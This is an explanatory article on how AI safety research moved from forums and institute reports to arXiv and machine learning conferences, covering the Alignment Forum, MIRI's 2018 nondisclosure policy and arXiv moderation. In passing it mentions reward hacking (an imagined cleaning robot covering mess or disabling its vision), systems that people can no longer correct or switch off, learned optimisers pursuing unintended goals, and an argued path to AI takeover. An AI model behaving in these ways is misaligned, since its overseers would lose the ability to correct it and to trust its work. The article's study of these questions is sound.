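# How AI safety research moved to arXiv and machine learning conferences after 2018

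## Where safety research appeared before 2018, and what changed

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems, especially highly capable ones, from causing serious harm. The field developed largely outside universities. In the 2000s, most of its writers worked at a few small institutes and published in those institutes' own reports, on blogs and, from 2009, on the discussion site LessWrong. Today researchers also publish safety work on arXiv, a server where scientists post papers without waiting for peer review, and at the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which accept hundreds of safety papers a year.

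One simple account of the change is that safety researchers adopted the habits of machine learning and academics responded by working on safety. Supporting this account requires separate evidence that safety papers became more numerous, that people from outside the safety community wrote many of them, and that the change of venue was the reason. A count of papers can establish only the first.

### What counts as AI safety

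Any account of where safety research appeared before 2018 depends on what counts as safety research. Under the narrow definition, it is research that tries to align, interpret or secure highly capable AI systems to prevent misalignment, misuse and loss of control. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its designers intended. Misuse means that a person uses a system for harmful ends, such as getting help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct a system or switch it off.

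In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used this definition to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Silva chose it because AI companies use much the same definition in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers require a company to act. Silva is nonetheless a critic of the definition, and the paper's thesis is that a field with this scope ignores harm to Black people.

Wider definitions of AI safety include robustness (whether a system still works on noisy or unfamiliar data), explainability (whether people can understand its decisions) and sometimes fairness between social groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has chapters on malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", and covers loss of control alongside ordinary unreliability and effects on the labour market. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying safety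 to existential risk (human extinction or something comparably final) excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and provokes resistance from people who doubt the extinction scenarios. To support a broader definition, they reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. Their search terms included every word beginning with "robust", which partly explains that result.

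Two studies that classified many of the same papers show how much the choice of definition matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, count robustness and explainability as safety but treat fairness as part of a separate field, AI ethics. Of 1,882 papers they labelled safety, Silva classified only 27% as safety under the narrow definition, 31% as reliability and explanation, 32% as general machine learning, and the rest as ethics. The two studies agreed on about four in five ethics papers, so the disagreement is mainly about what counts as safety. Some of it comes from fine distinctions, such as Silva classifying an attack that fools an image classifier as reliability but one that fools a large language model as safety.

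In the narrow sense, an AI safety paper is one mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. The term has that meaning here unless a study defines it differently.

### Kinds of publication, from forum post to journal

Researchers can make a result public in at least six ways. A forum post is an article on a discussion site where readers can comment. A technical report is a paper that an organisation issues under its own name. A preprint is a paper released before, or without, peer review, in which other experts read a paper and advise on whether to accept it. A workshop paper is presented at a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with its own lighter selection process. A main-track paper has passed the conference's full review and appears in its proceedings, the permanent published record. A journal article goes through an editor, usually with rounds of revision.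 Main-track papers carry the most weight in a machine learning career, as journal articles do in most other sciences.

| Kind | Who checks it | Usual wait | Can scholars find and cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Readers, through comments and votes, once it is up | Minutes | They can cite the web page, but scholarly databases mostly miss it |
| Technical report | Colleagues at the issuing organisation | As long as the organisation likes | Yes, though databases cover reports unevenly |
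| Preprint | On arXiv, volunteers who screen submissions but do not review them | A few days | Yes, easily through Google Scholar; curated databases often leave preprints out |
| Workshop paper | A few reviewers, with a light touch | One or two months | Usually online, but seldom in formal proceedings |
| Main-track paper | Several reviewers, and a senior researcher who weighs their reports | Three to five months | Yes, in indexed proceedings |
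| Journal article | An editor and reviewers | A few months to more than a year | Yes, in every major database |

The same work often appears in several of these forms. Roytburg and Miller left arXiv out of their study partly because authors post papers there while a conference is still considering them, so counting both would count those papers twice. The last two rows also overlap, because the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) certifies some of its papers for presentation at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, according to TMLR's *Accepted papers*.

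Moving from a forum post to a preprint helps a writer most in reaching academic readers, because scholars find literature by searching databases and following citations, and forum posts are hard to find either way. For example, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 known papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used the AI model Claude to read the roughly 3,000 that Claude confidently classed as safety. Its author warns that such a search underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv entry. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus, also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, though they acknowledge that parts of the community treat both as central.

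Informal channels distribute research quickly but check less of it. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a 2026 plan for a peer-reviewed journal, says that online distribution is extremely fast and that a few papers get deep scrutiny, but that most never get an expert reading because universities give no credit for that kind of reviewing. It also says that workshops filter poorly for quality, are expensive to attend and don't give authors a formal publication. These criticisms come from people promoting their own journal. They propose to pay reviewers and credit them by name, according to *An alignment journal coming soon*, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, according to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*.

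### The position around 2018

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was the oldest of the specialist institutes. It issued technical reports, including a research agenda on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an idealised reasoner should make decisions and handle uncertainty about logic. In March 2015 MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum to the public for technical discussion of that agenda and similar problems. Researchers had already used the site privately for several months, which probably explains why the *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to 2014.

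The first posts were for specialists, and few people in a machine learning department would have been working on the problems they covered. One used modal fixed points, a tool from mathematical logic, to formalise logical causality. Another dealt with why an agent cannot choose well merely by conditioning on its own action. MIRI's researchers also used academic channels. In 2015 they presented a paper on corrigibility, the property of an agent that lets people correct it, at a workshop of the AI conference AAAI, and in 2017 they published their agent foundations agenda as a chapter in a Springer book.

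A paper from inside the machine learning industry took a different line. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make some other mistake in building the system. They set out five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

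- *Negative side effects:* the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- *Reward hacking:* given a reward for seeing no mess, it covers the mess up or disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight:* it must learn to throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, although it can only occasionally ask people what belongs to them.
- *Safe exploration:* it may experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
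- *Distributional shift:* habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) groups five problems by cause. Negative side effects and reward hacking arise from a wrong objective, scalable oversight from an objective that is right but impractical to check often, and unsafe exploration and distributional shift from the learning process. The paper reviewed a large existing literature on robustness and safe exploration, and argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines. Olah (2016) announced it on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and asked for concerns grounded in real machine learning research.

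*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, found readers without a conference, and Google's publications page still lists it as an arXiv preprint. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which argues that current frameworks miss aspects of real accidents, discusses it because it is a commonly cited taxonomy. The original paper differed from MIRI's forum in subject matter, vocabulary and its authors' employers as well as in where it appeared, so we cannot tell from its reception which of these differences won it readers.

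Other safety papers reached machine learning readers in the same years. At NeurIPS in 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine learns what a person wants while the two act together. At the same conference a year later, Christiano and colleagues showed how to train an agent from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In November 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind posted *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments, on arXiv. Each environment has a performance function that the agent cannot see, so an experimenter can check whether an agent that collects a high reward has also behaved as its designers wished.

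By 2018 there was enough of this work for a large general conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), to publish a review of it. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter of the Australian National University, collects references on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They compared research agendas from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute, and found that several problems recurred under different names. For example, what MIRI called error tolerance was close to what DeepMind studied as safe interruptibility. They also saw a shift from "lofty" questions about AGI towards concrete machine learning problems, which had gone so far in Berkeley's agenda that "the connection to AGI has all but vanished".

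Their review also shows how mixed the publication channels had become. It cites blog posts alongside conference papers, and takes one of its design ideas, agents that seek approval for each action instead of pursuing a goal, from a series of posts by Christiano. The conference version does not have room for the full list of references, so a footnote refers readers to the longer version on arXiv.

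### A rise that began before 2018

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) measured this trend in *AI safety*, an early statistical study of publications. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. They refined their search terms on Scopus until about nine in ten sampled results were relevant, then ran the same terms on all three databases. They found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015.

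The study's definition of safety was very broad. It covered AI ethics, policy, privacy, fairness and explainability as well as value alignment and reward hacking, and one query accepted any item that contained both "artificial intelligence" and "interpretable". *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers in the results than any other journal, and fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms were among the most common keywords. Interpretability and explainability accounted for most of the growth, while reward hacking and interruptibility, which are much closer to the concerns of MIRI and DeepMind, remained small topics. The study is therefore good evidence that research on the trustworthiness of AI in general increased, but weak evidence about safety research in the narrow sense.

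Other AI subfields grew at about the same time as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see growth in their sample from 2016 and attribute part of it to the spread of deep learning. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) tracks five subfields of AI and finds that publication sped up after 2015 in all of them. Safety papers would probably have multiplied in those years wherever safety researchers had decided to publish.

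Databases also miss work that never reached an indexed outlet. Juric and colleagues wrote that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared at best as preprints and otherwise in blogs and their comments, which made ideas harder to share and easier to reinvent. Some research was never published. Late in 2018, MIRI, the institute behind the earlier forum, announced that it would keep its research private by default, so it was publishing less in the same year that the AI Alignment Forum opened.

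The year 2018 is therefore a convenient marker for a change of degree. Safety papers had already appeared on arXiv and at conferences by then, and they were still rare in 2020. Silva sorted 6,946 papers from that year, of which 34 were safety papers in the narrow sense.

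## The AI Alignment Forum as a curated alternative to a journal

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where an invited group of researchers publish and discuss technical work on alignment. Anyone can read it, but only members can post without approval. The developers of LessWrong built it in 2018. They announced a beta version on 10 July and launched the full site on 29 October, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

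### Why the founders chose a forum over a journal

The AI Alignment Forum replaced MIRI's Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. Arnold (2018) explained in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that the older site was difficult to maintain and made it hard to bring in new researchers. It also focused on agent foundations, which was only one approach to alignment, and the developers wanted people with different approaches to talk to each other. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) promised to import everything from the old site and keep its links working.

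The founders of the AI Alignment Forum thought that about 50 to 100 people worked in the field, and that no existing site suited discussion among them. In the forum's launch FAQ, they reported a survey asking 34 people they had invited to the beta how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. On its scale, 4 meant once every week or two and 5 meant a third of everything they saw. Respondents wanted machine learning work of the kind done at OpenAI and DeepMind (an average of 4.2) almost as often as theoretical work of the kind done at MIRI (4.4), which had filled the older forum.

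The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum offered "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They wanted stricter selection than LessWrong had, and common standards for the field. Journals provide both, but the founders tried to get them outside the venues that academics read and get credit for.

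The forum competed with conferences because a researcher who could get comments within days from the people best placed to judge a result had less reason to spend months turning it into a conference paper. Even so, some forum posts later became academic papers.

### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

MIRI moved away from academic publishing in a different way. On 22 November 2018, less than four weeks after the forum's launch, MIRI's then executive director, Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update* that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Under this policy, new results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

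One reason was the risk of helping people build dangerous systems faster. Soares explained it with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper bound on a result, so a programmer knows how large the error can be, but it doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like that, Soares thought the institute should spread them widely. An engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. Ideas of that kind could speed up AI in general, and Soares thought it very difficult to predict which kind MIRI would produce.

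MIRI's researchers, including Soares, had noticed that the same worry made them avoid ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. Soares also thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took a lot of time and did little to help them.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback from researchers elsewhere, and have less to show donors. He still predicted that the policy would speed up the institute's research overall, but outsiders could hardly check this while the results stayed private.

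In a footnote to the announcement, Soares wrote that he knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose main contribution was to make its authors a little less confused about a question. Such a conclusion usually sounds obvious once stated, so it is hard to present as an impressive result. On this view, MIRI's work was poorly suited to conferences even when the institute was willing to publish it.

MIRI still published some of its writing under the policy. Its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), which came out four days after the announcement, lists several new alignment posts. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, one of the series that opened the forum. It deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, unlike a chess program, which is separate from the board.

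### How a post reaches the forum

At launch, the AI Alignment Forum's founders planned to let one moderator at each of OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI invite members. They expected membership to grow slowly. Working on alignment for a living does not qualify someone to join, according to the forum's August 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*. The maintainers usually invite a person only after several members have become enthusiastic about that person's work.

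Everything that members write on the forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Those replies stay on LessWrong unless someone promotes them, or copies them to the forum. The forum is therefore a filtered view of LessWrong, where readers can find the full discussion.

For someone who is not a member, the process has worked like this since August 2021:

1. The writer posts on LessWrong, or submits the text on the Alignment Forum, in which case it appears on LessWrong straight away.
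2. LessWrong users read it, comment and vote. The writer can go on editing it.
3. Any forum member can promote the text. If the writer submitted it on the forum, an administrator decides within three days and gives at least one sentence of explanation for a refusal.
4. After promotion, the writer can answer comments on that text on the forum itself.
5. If members promote a writer's work often, the administrators may offer full membership.

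Researchers who are not members can also contribute to the forum. By August 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, and there were several times as many contributors as members.

### Votes and a yearly review in place of referees

Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. The forum keeps its own karma, separate from LessWrong's, so that its scores reflect the opinions of alignment researchers more closely. Members can vote, and so can anyone who has had a contribution promoted. LessWrong shows both scores, while the forum shows only its own.

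In the 2021 FAQ, the maintainers described this "distributed rating of quality" as peer review. Unlike a journal referee, who agrees to read a particular paper and has to give reasons for a verdict, a forum voter need not finish the post or explain the vote. Journal editors also have to find someone to read every paper they send out for review, but nobody does this for forum posts.

The LessWrong Review, a yearly event in which users reassess older posts, is a slower check. For example, a 2024 LessWrong post announcing the first meeting of ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment, became eligible for review only at the end of 2025. Users nominate posts, cast preliminary votes that help reviewers choose what to read, and write reviews. The site then features the top fifty or so. Because of the delay, reviewers can see whether anyone has found an idea useful, which journal referees cannot.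 But an error that nobody noticed at first can go uncorrected for a year or more before the post is reviewed.

### Closed membership and academic outsiders

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), an academic described his difficulty joining the forum. He and a co-author, Owen Shen, had written a long survey of research on interpretable machine learning, with summaries of 70 papers. It had appeared on the forum, but he could not answer comments on it because he was not a member. He had applied three times and reached the moderators only through a personal contact. An earlier discussion, *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, already contained a complaint that applicants had no idea what sort of work would get them in.

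An administrator apologised in the comments on the membership post, explaining that the trouble with replies was a bug affecting co-authors and that the application form only collected information, so applicants should not expect an answer. But the administrator defended closed membership. Before the launch, almost every researcher the team consulted had refused to take part in an open forum because the quality of most open forums is so low. The administrator also argued that members choose what to promote, which makes them more like a journal's editors or a conference's reviewers than its authors, and academics can't simply sign up for those jobs either. Anyone could also comment on LessWrong and get a reply, which few journals offer.

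The academic was not persuaded. He had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it with other researchers there, than to get a post onto the forum. He expected colleagues to react badly when they learned that they had to go through a site about rationality and hope that somebody would promote their comments. He wrote that most AI researchers still thought the long-term safety community held fringe beliefs, that candidates for professorships avoided the subject in their job talks, and that a closed forum would make the community's reputation worse.

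The administrator had decided that his record fell short, but admitted that the moderators might have a blind spot about his subject, interpretability. Papers on it could appear in ordinary computer science venues, so much of the work was outside what the moderators read. This is a serious weakness in a forum meant to serve a whole field, because the people who chose its content knew least about the safety research that other academics were most likely to read.

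During the argument, the administrator said that explaining every rejection would take two or three full-time staff, and the academic suggested limiting each explanation to one sentence. The team did change the rules that August, opening a queue with a three-day limit and one-sentence reasons for rejection. This was close to what the academic had asked for, and it made the forum a little more like a journal.

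### Trials of formal review

Forum discussion has advantages over peer review for work on alignment. Farquhar, a machine learning researcher who works on alignment, listed reasons why his colleagues avoided peer-reviewed venues. He said that a four-month wait was considered good, and that most reviewers didn't know the subject, so they complained about side issues. Many reviewers also put little effort into their reports, and many alignment researchers had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept. On the forum, an author can get comments within hours from people who know the problem well.

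Farquhar nevertheless wanted more formal review. Researchers already sent drafts to one another, but he thought they got too little criticism from people who did not share their assumptions. Such criticism is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to write, so a volunteer system will produce less of it than the field needs.

In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, three forum users, Shimi, Collman and Perret, tried to learn what peer review for alignment would look like by reviewing posts themselves. On 16 February 2021, Shimi asked readers for posts to review in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*. The plan was to write detailed reviews, ask authors and readers whether they had helped, and eventually draft guidelines for an official process. One review covered "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", a post about what AI developers could do with a trillion times as much computing power. A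 reader objected that academic reviews are usually private for good reason, and that public criticism might discourage people from writing. Shimi still preferred public reviews but agreed to warn authors beforehand.

Some of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it had no official status, and the forum still had no official review process when posts from 2021 came up for the yearly review. A member of the team then wrote *Review AI Alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI Alignment review*, which proposed using the yearly review as a test. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts. The writer had often heard people wish for more review, but had hesitated to set up anything official because people in the field agreed so little about what good work looked like.

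Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted that reviews by forum users would help. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Referees in established fields spend most of their effort on the details of a paper, and Shah thought typical commenters on the two sites did not know enough machine learning to do that. He gave detailed feedback on papers privately. Making it public would take perhaps ten times the work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds.

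Shah's objection is strongest for experimental work. Many of the people able to find a mistake in agent foundations work were probably already on the forum, so discussion there could reasonably substitute for refereeing. An experiment with a neural network needs readers who can check its code, statistics and comparisons with other methods, and far more of those people review for conferences. Even thorough discussion on a poorly indexed forum counts for little elsewhere. A university considering a job candidate cannot easily tell a carefully checked post from a popular one.

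### The forum in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026 the AI Alignment Forum's guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still gave the forum's membership as 50 to 100 and repeated the rules from 2021. The membership figure may be old, as it is the same as at the launch, when the founders thought about that many people worked in the whole field. Readers had complained in the comments that the guide's reading list was out of date and contained nothing on interpretability, and someone on the team had agreed that it needed work.

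The forum belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that also runs LessWrong. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, which is not a neutral source, Lightcone presented the forum mainly as a success in teaching. It argued that in 2017 learning the field from public sources was either impossible or took more than 200 hours, because so much depended on conversations with a few researchers, and that by 2020 many people could do it in 20 to 30 hours. Lightcone quoted Shah's 2020 judgement that the forum had raised the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10", a large improvement that still left much to do.

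The same appeal described two threats to the forum. The first was that new content on LessWrong had more than tripled, and much of it was AI-generated text that broke the site's rules. This makes a filter more useful, but it also gives the people who run it more to read. The second was that Lightcone, which needed about $2 million for 2026, expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

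Some alignment researchers have returned to the idea of a journal. ILIAD (2025) described its conference proceedings as a way to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. The first issue contained nine workshop papers. For the second, the editors offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing a public summary of the review discussion. They estimated the total at about $850 a paper.

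The Alignment Journal, a sister project, gives priority to work that deserves more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but has little chance at a machine learning conference. Soares had complained of much the same gap in 2018. The journal's organisers don't treat the forum as a substitute for academic publication, and submissions normally have to be on arXiv or another standard preprint server already. But under the journal's draft policies, the organisers will announce new submissions on the forum so that interested readers can volunteer as reviewers.

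## From forum post to arXiv preprint

An alignment researcher can turn a forum post into an arXiv paper, which academics are much more likely to find. Submitting is free, but arXiv's volunteers reject some submissions, and turning a post into an acceptable paper has taken some writers more than a hundred hours. Since late 2025 arXiv has tightened its rules, mainly to keep out poor papers written with AI, but the new rules also exclude several kinds of writing common in AI safety.

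### What happens to a submission

Before someone submits to an arXiv subject area for the first time, an established arXiv author usually has to endorse them. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the area that were submitted between three months and five years earlier. arXiv asks them to confirm that the new paper suits the subject area and to refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to check whether the paper is correct.

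A doctoral student can get an endorsement by emailing a supervisor. A writer with no colleagues on arXiv has to ask strangers, typically people whose papers the new one cites, and arXiv discourages asking many of them at once. Some endorsers set their own conditions. One computer scientist asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review before deciding. A paper can therefore be turned down for endorsement before any moderator has seen it.

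The author also picks a subject class. Most technical safety work fits cs.LG (machine learning) or cs.AI (artificial intelligence), while conceptual and policy papers more often go in cs.CY (computers and society). The choice affects who notices the paper, because arXiv announces new work by class. On LessWrong, one experienced user advised against filing deep learning work under cs.AI alone. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv recommended listing few extra classes, because the moderators of every listed class can raise objections. Moderators can also move a paper to a class they think fits better.

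Then the author uploads the paper. arXiv prefers source files in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most mathematicians and computer scientists use, and expects them for any paper written in LaTeX. It also accepts PDFs made with other software, and one forum user got a Word document through after formatting it to look like LaTeX. Uploading is easy for people who already use LaTeX, and the mathematician said that a whole submission usually took him less than 15 minutes. But forum posts are written in a web editor, so their authors have to convert the equations and figures and replace links with formal citations.

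Moderation is the main obstacle after that. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv relies on hundreds of subject experts, who make quick checks. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it, which is what happens to the vast majority. Technical faults such as scanned pages can also hold a paper up, and authors may ask about a delay after 48 hours, according to *Why is my submission on Hold?*

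Moderators can also refuse a paper for its content. arXiv typically turns away opinion pieces, proposals for future research, course projects, workshop summaries, undergraduate research and very short work, according to *Policies for specific content types*. An author can appeal, and arXiv settles most appeals within two weeks. But it gives no detailed feedback, treats a second refusal as final and sometimes requires a conventional journal to accept the paper before it will consider the appeal, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*.

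arXiv publishes papers that pass its checks at 20:00 US Eastern time, Sunday to Thursday. The daily submission cutoff is 14:00, according to *Availability of submissions*, so a paper that isn't held up waits between six hours and a little over three days. Once public, the paper is permanent, and the author can add new versions but cannot simply delete it. Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic literature, picks up new arXiv papers without further work by the author.

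### The case for moving posts to arXiv

In 2022 Jan Brauner, a machine learning researcher, argued on LessWrong that many posts there and on the Alignment Forum should also be on arXiv. Scholars would find them through Google Scholar, and people who follow new arXiv papers but never visit the forums would see them. The work could also accumulate citations, which Brauner expected to make it look more worth reading and so bring more readers and further citations. Some of the new readers might send useful criticism from outside the alignment community. A conference paper would bring even more readers and citations, but it would take a lot of extra work. Brauner thought an arXiv submission could take less than an hour if everything went well.

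Brauner wanted research contributions on arXiv, especially those meant for a wider audience than LessWrong's, but not most LessWrong posts. For essays aimed at AI researchers in general, Brauner suggested magazines, from *Towards Data Science* up to *MIT Technology Review*. Brauner gave the example of Ajeya Cotra's long post arguing that, without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover.

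Several readers added other reasons. One had worked as a research consultant, summarising evidence for governments and companies, and had almost always left out work that was not in Google Scholar or the publication repositories. On this account, a post that exists only on a forum also doesn't reach policymakers, who read such summaries even if they never read the research itself. Another reader pointed out that machine learning researchers look more credible when they cite arXiv than when they cite LessWrong. A third thought it useful to share work without signalling membership of a group that outsiders might consider strange.

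The main disagreement was over quality. One reader wanted only the community's best work on arXiv, and suggested that posts with less than 300 hours of work behind them probably did not belong there. He said arXiv's moderators had told some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project. He worried that a stream of half-formed ideas would annoy the moderators and make them less welcoming to alignment papers in general.

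Others wanted to make the process easier. A LessWrong developer had almost finished a tool that exported posts as academic-looking PDFs, and offered to complete it if enough people were interested. Someone else asked whether a third party could choose the best posts, format them and submit them, so that the writers wouldn't have to do anything. The experience of people who had tried to turn posts into preprints suggests that the text itself usually needs more than minor changes, which neither proposal allowed for.

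### What conversion took in practice

David Manheim, who had helped turn several pieces of forum work into papers, supplied most of the figures. The most successful of these papers was on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had written a post distinguishing four ways in which this happens. Manheim estimated that discussion of the post took about 50 hours. The two authors and the people who helped them edit then spent a combined 100 hours or so extending the argument, writing it in LaTeX, drawing diagrams and polishing the text.

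The paper was cited 7 times in its first year and about 50 more times by 2022. Manheim thought the extra exposure had made the work very worthwhile. The paper is also a counterexample to the 300-hour rule, counting only the work on the post itself, which Manheim put at well under 300 hours. The authors had spent much longer than that thinking about the subject beforehand.

A second conversion began with a post by Issa Rice about why people work on agent foundations. Rice spent perhaps 20 hours writing the post, not counting the reading and thinking behind it, and logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim, the co-author, spent another 20 to 60 hours on the paper. The total was therefore between 109 and 149 hours, which surprised Manheim, who settled on about 150. Turning the post into a paper took at least five times as long as writing it.

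Some of those hours went into additional text, figures and citations, which Manheim considered real improvements. He saw no such value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with LaTeX margins and diagrams. A writer deciding whether to convert a post is therefore partly deciding whether the argument deserves more work, which Brauner's estimate of an hour does not include.

Conversion took relatively little work when the forum posts already amounted to a report. Manheim's team had written a series about a project to model the risks of transformative AI, which had taken at least 1,000 hours and probably closer to 3,000. Compiling the series into a single document took a couple of thousand dollars' worth of editing, or a few dozen hours. The team didn't use LaTeX and its diagrams were screenshots, but arXiv accepted the report. When Manheim wrote about these conversions, Google had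 not indexed any citations of either this report or the agent foundations paper. Of the three conversions, only the Goodhart paper had shown the cycle of readers and citations that Brauner described, but the other two were still fairly new.

### Refusals

Neel Nanda's work on grokking shows how a strong result can fail moderation. Grokking is a puzzling pattern in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts answering new ones correctly. Nanda trained a small network to do modular addition (which wraps round, as on a clock face) and worked out the algorithm it had learned, which used trigonometry. He published this on the forum in August 2022.

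Nanda first saved the post as a PDF and uploaded it. arXiv refused it, giving its content type as "Blog post". He had also been paying someone about $200 to convert the text to LaTeX, but arXiv refused that version too, without giving a reason. One commenter reported that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had apparently liked the content of the analysis. Others blamed the formatting, which explains the first refusal better than the second.

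The research reached arXiv in January 2023 as *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a conventional paper that Nanda wrote with four co-authors. Moderators had rejected the work twice, and arXiv may have accepted this version because of its new form, its additional authors or a different moderator. The work was nonetheless good enough for ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, which accepted the paper for its 2023 conference within months of the rejections.

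Steven Byrnes had a similar experience with a series on the safety of brain-like AGI, meaning AGI built on principles similar to the human brain's. He hired someone to write scripts that turned the posts into a single PDF. arXiv refused it without explanation, so he put it on OSF, another site that hosts preprints. Byrnes thought the reason might have been the single-column format, the lack of LaTeX, the casual tone, the funny pictures, the unusual mix of disciplines or the small amount of mathematics. He was content with OSF, which gave him a stable document to cite but not the audience that follows arXiv's daily lists.

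Another commenter said that arXiv had refused safety work before and was especially hostile to independent researchers without a doctorate. But Manheim had posted papers without an affiliation and had no trouble. arXiv had even accepted one that he now considered poorly researched and regretted posting. He guessed that arXiv would rarely object to an alignment post with more than 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum or 100 on LessWrong. These are individual reports, and refused papers leave no public trace, so they can't establish how often arXiv turned safety work away. They suggest that its quick checks select for the appearance of a research paper more reliably than for quality.

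Writers can avoid most of these problems by planning for both audiences from the start. In mid-2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors released *Risks from Learned Optimization* on arXiv and, within days, as a series of five posts on the Alignment Forum. The paper examines what happens if training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal differs from the one its designers trained it on. It contains no experiments, but it has the definitions, sections and references of an ordinary paper. Hubinger and his co-authors based the posts on the paper, so they had no conversion to do afterwards, and they got both quick discussion on the forum and a citable text on arXiv.

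### New rules since late 2025

arXiv's workload has grown enormously since Brauner wrote. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter produced almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The journalist Gault (2026) wrote that submissions in computer science had grown sixfold in those two years, while Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response, gave the same figure for cs.AI alone. The narrower claim is much more plausible. If the whole of computer science had grown sixfold, its growth would have exceeded arXiv's total increase unless it had supplied less than a fifth of submissions in 2024, and its share was far larger than that.

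The first new restriction came on 31 October 2025. Review articles and position papers in computer science must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a view. The technology news site 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of reviews a month and described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of old rules. It had never promised to take either kind of paper, but moderators had accepted some by authors they knew on subjects that interested academics. They now want documents proving that the paper has passed review.

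arXiv changed its endorsement rule on 21 January 2026. Until then, an email address from a reputable university or research institution was enough for a first-time author. Now an established author in the field must vouch for newcomers from universities too, although people who have already posted in the same section are exempt, Library Learning Space (2026) reported. Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. At least in mathematics, newcomers can still avoid asking for an endorsement if they have an institutional address and have claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*.

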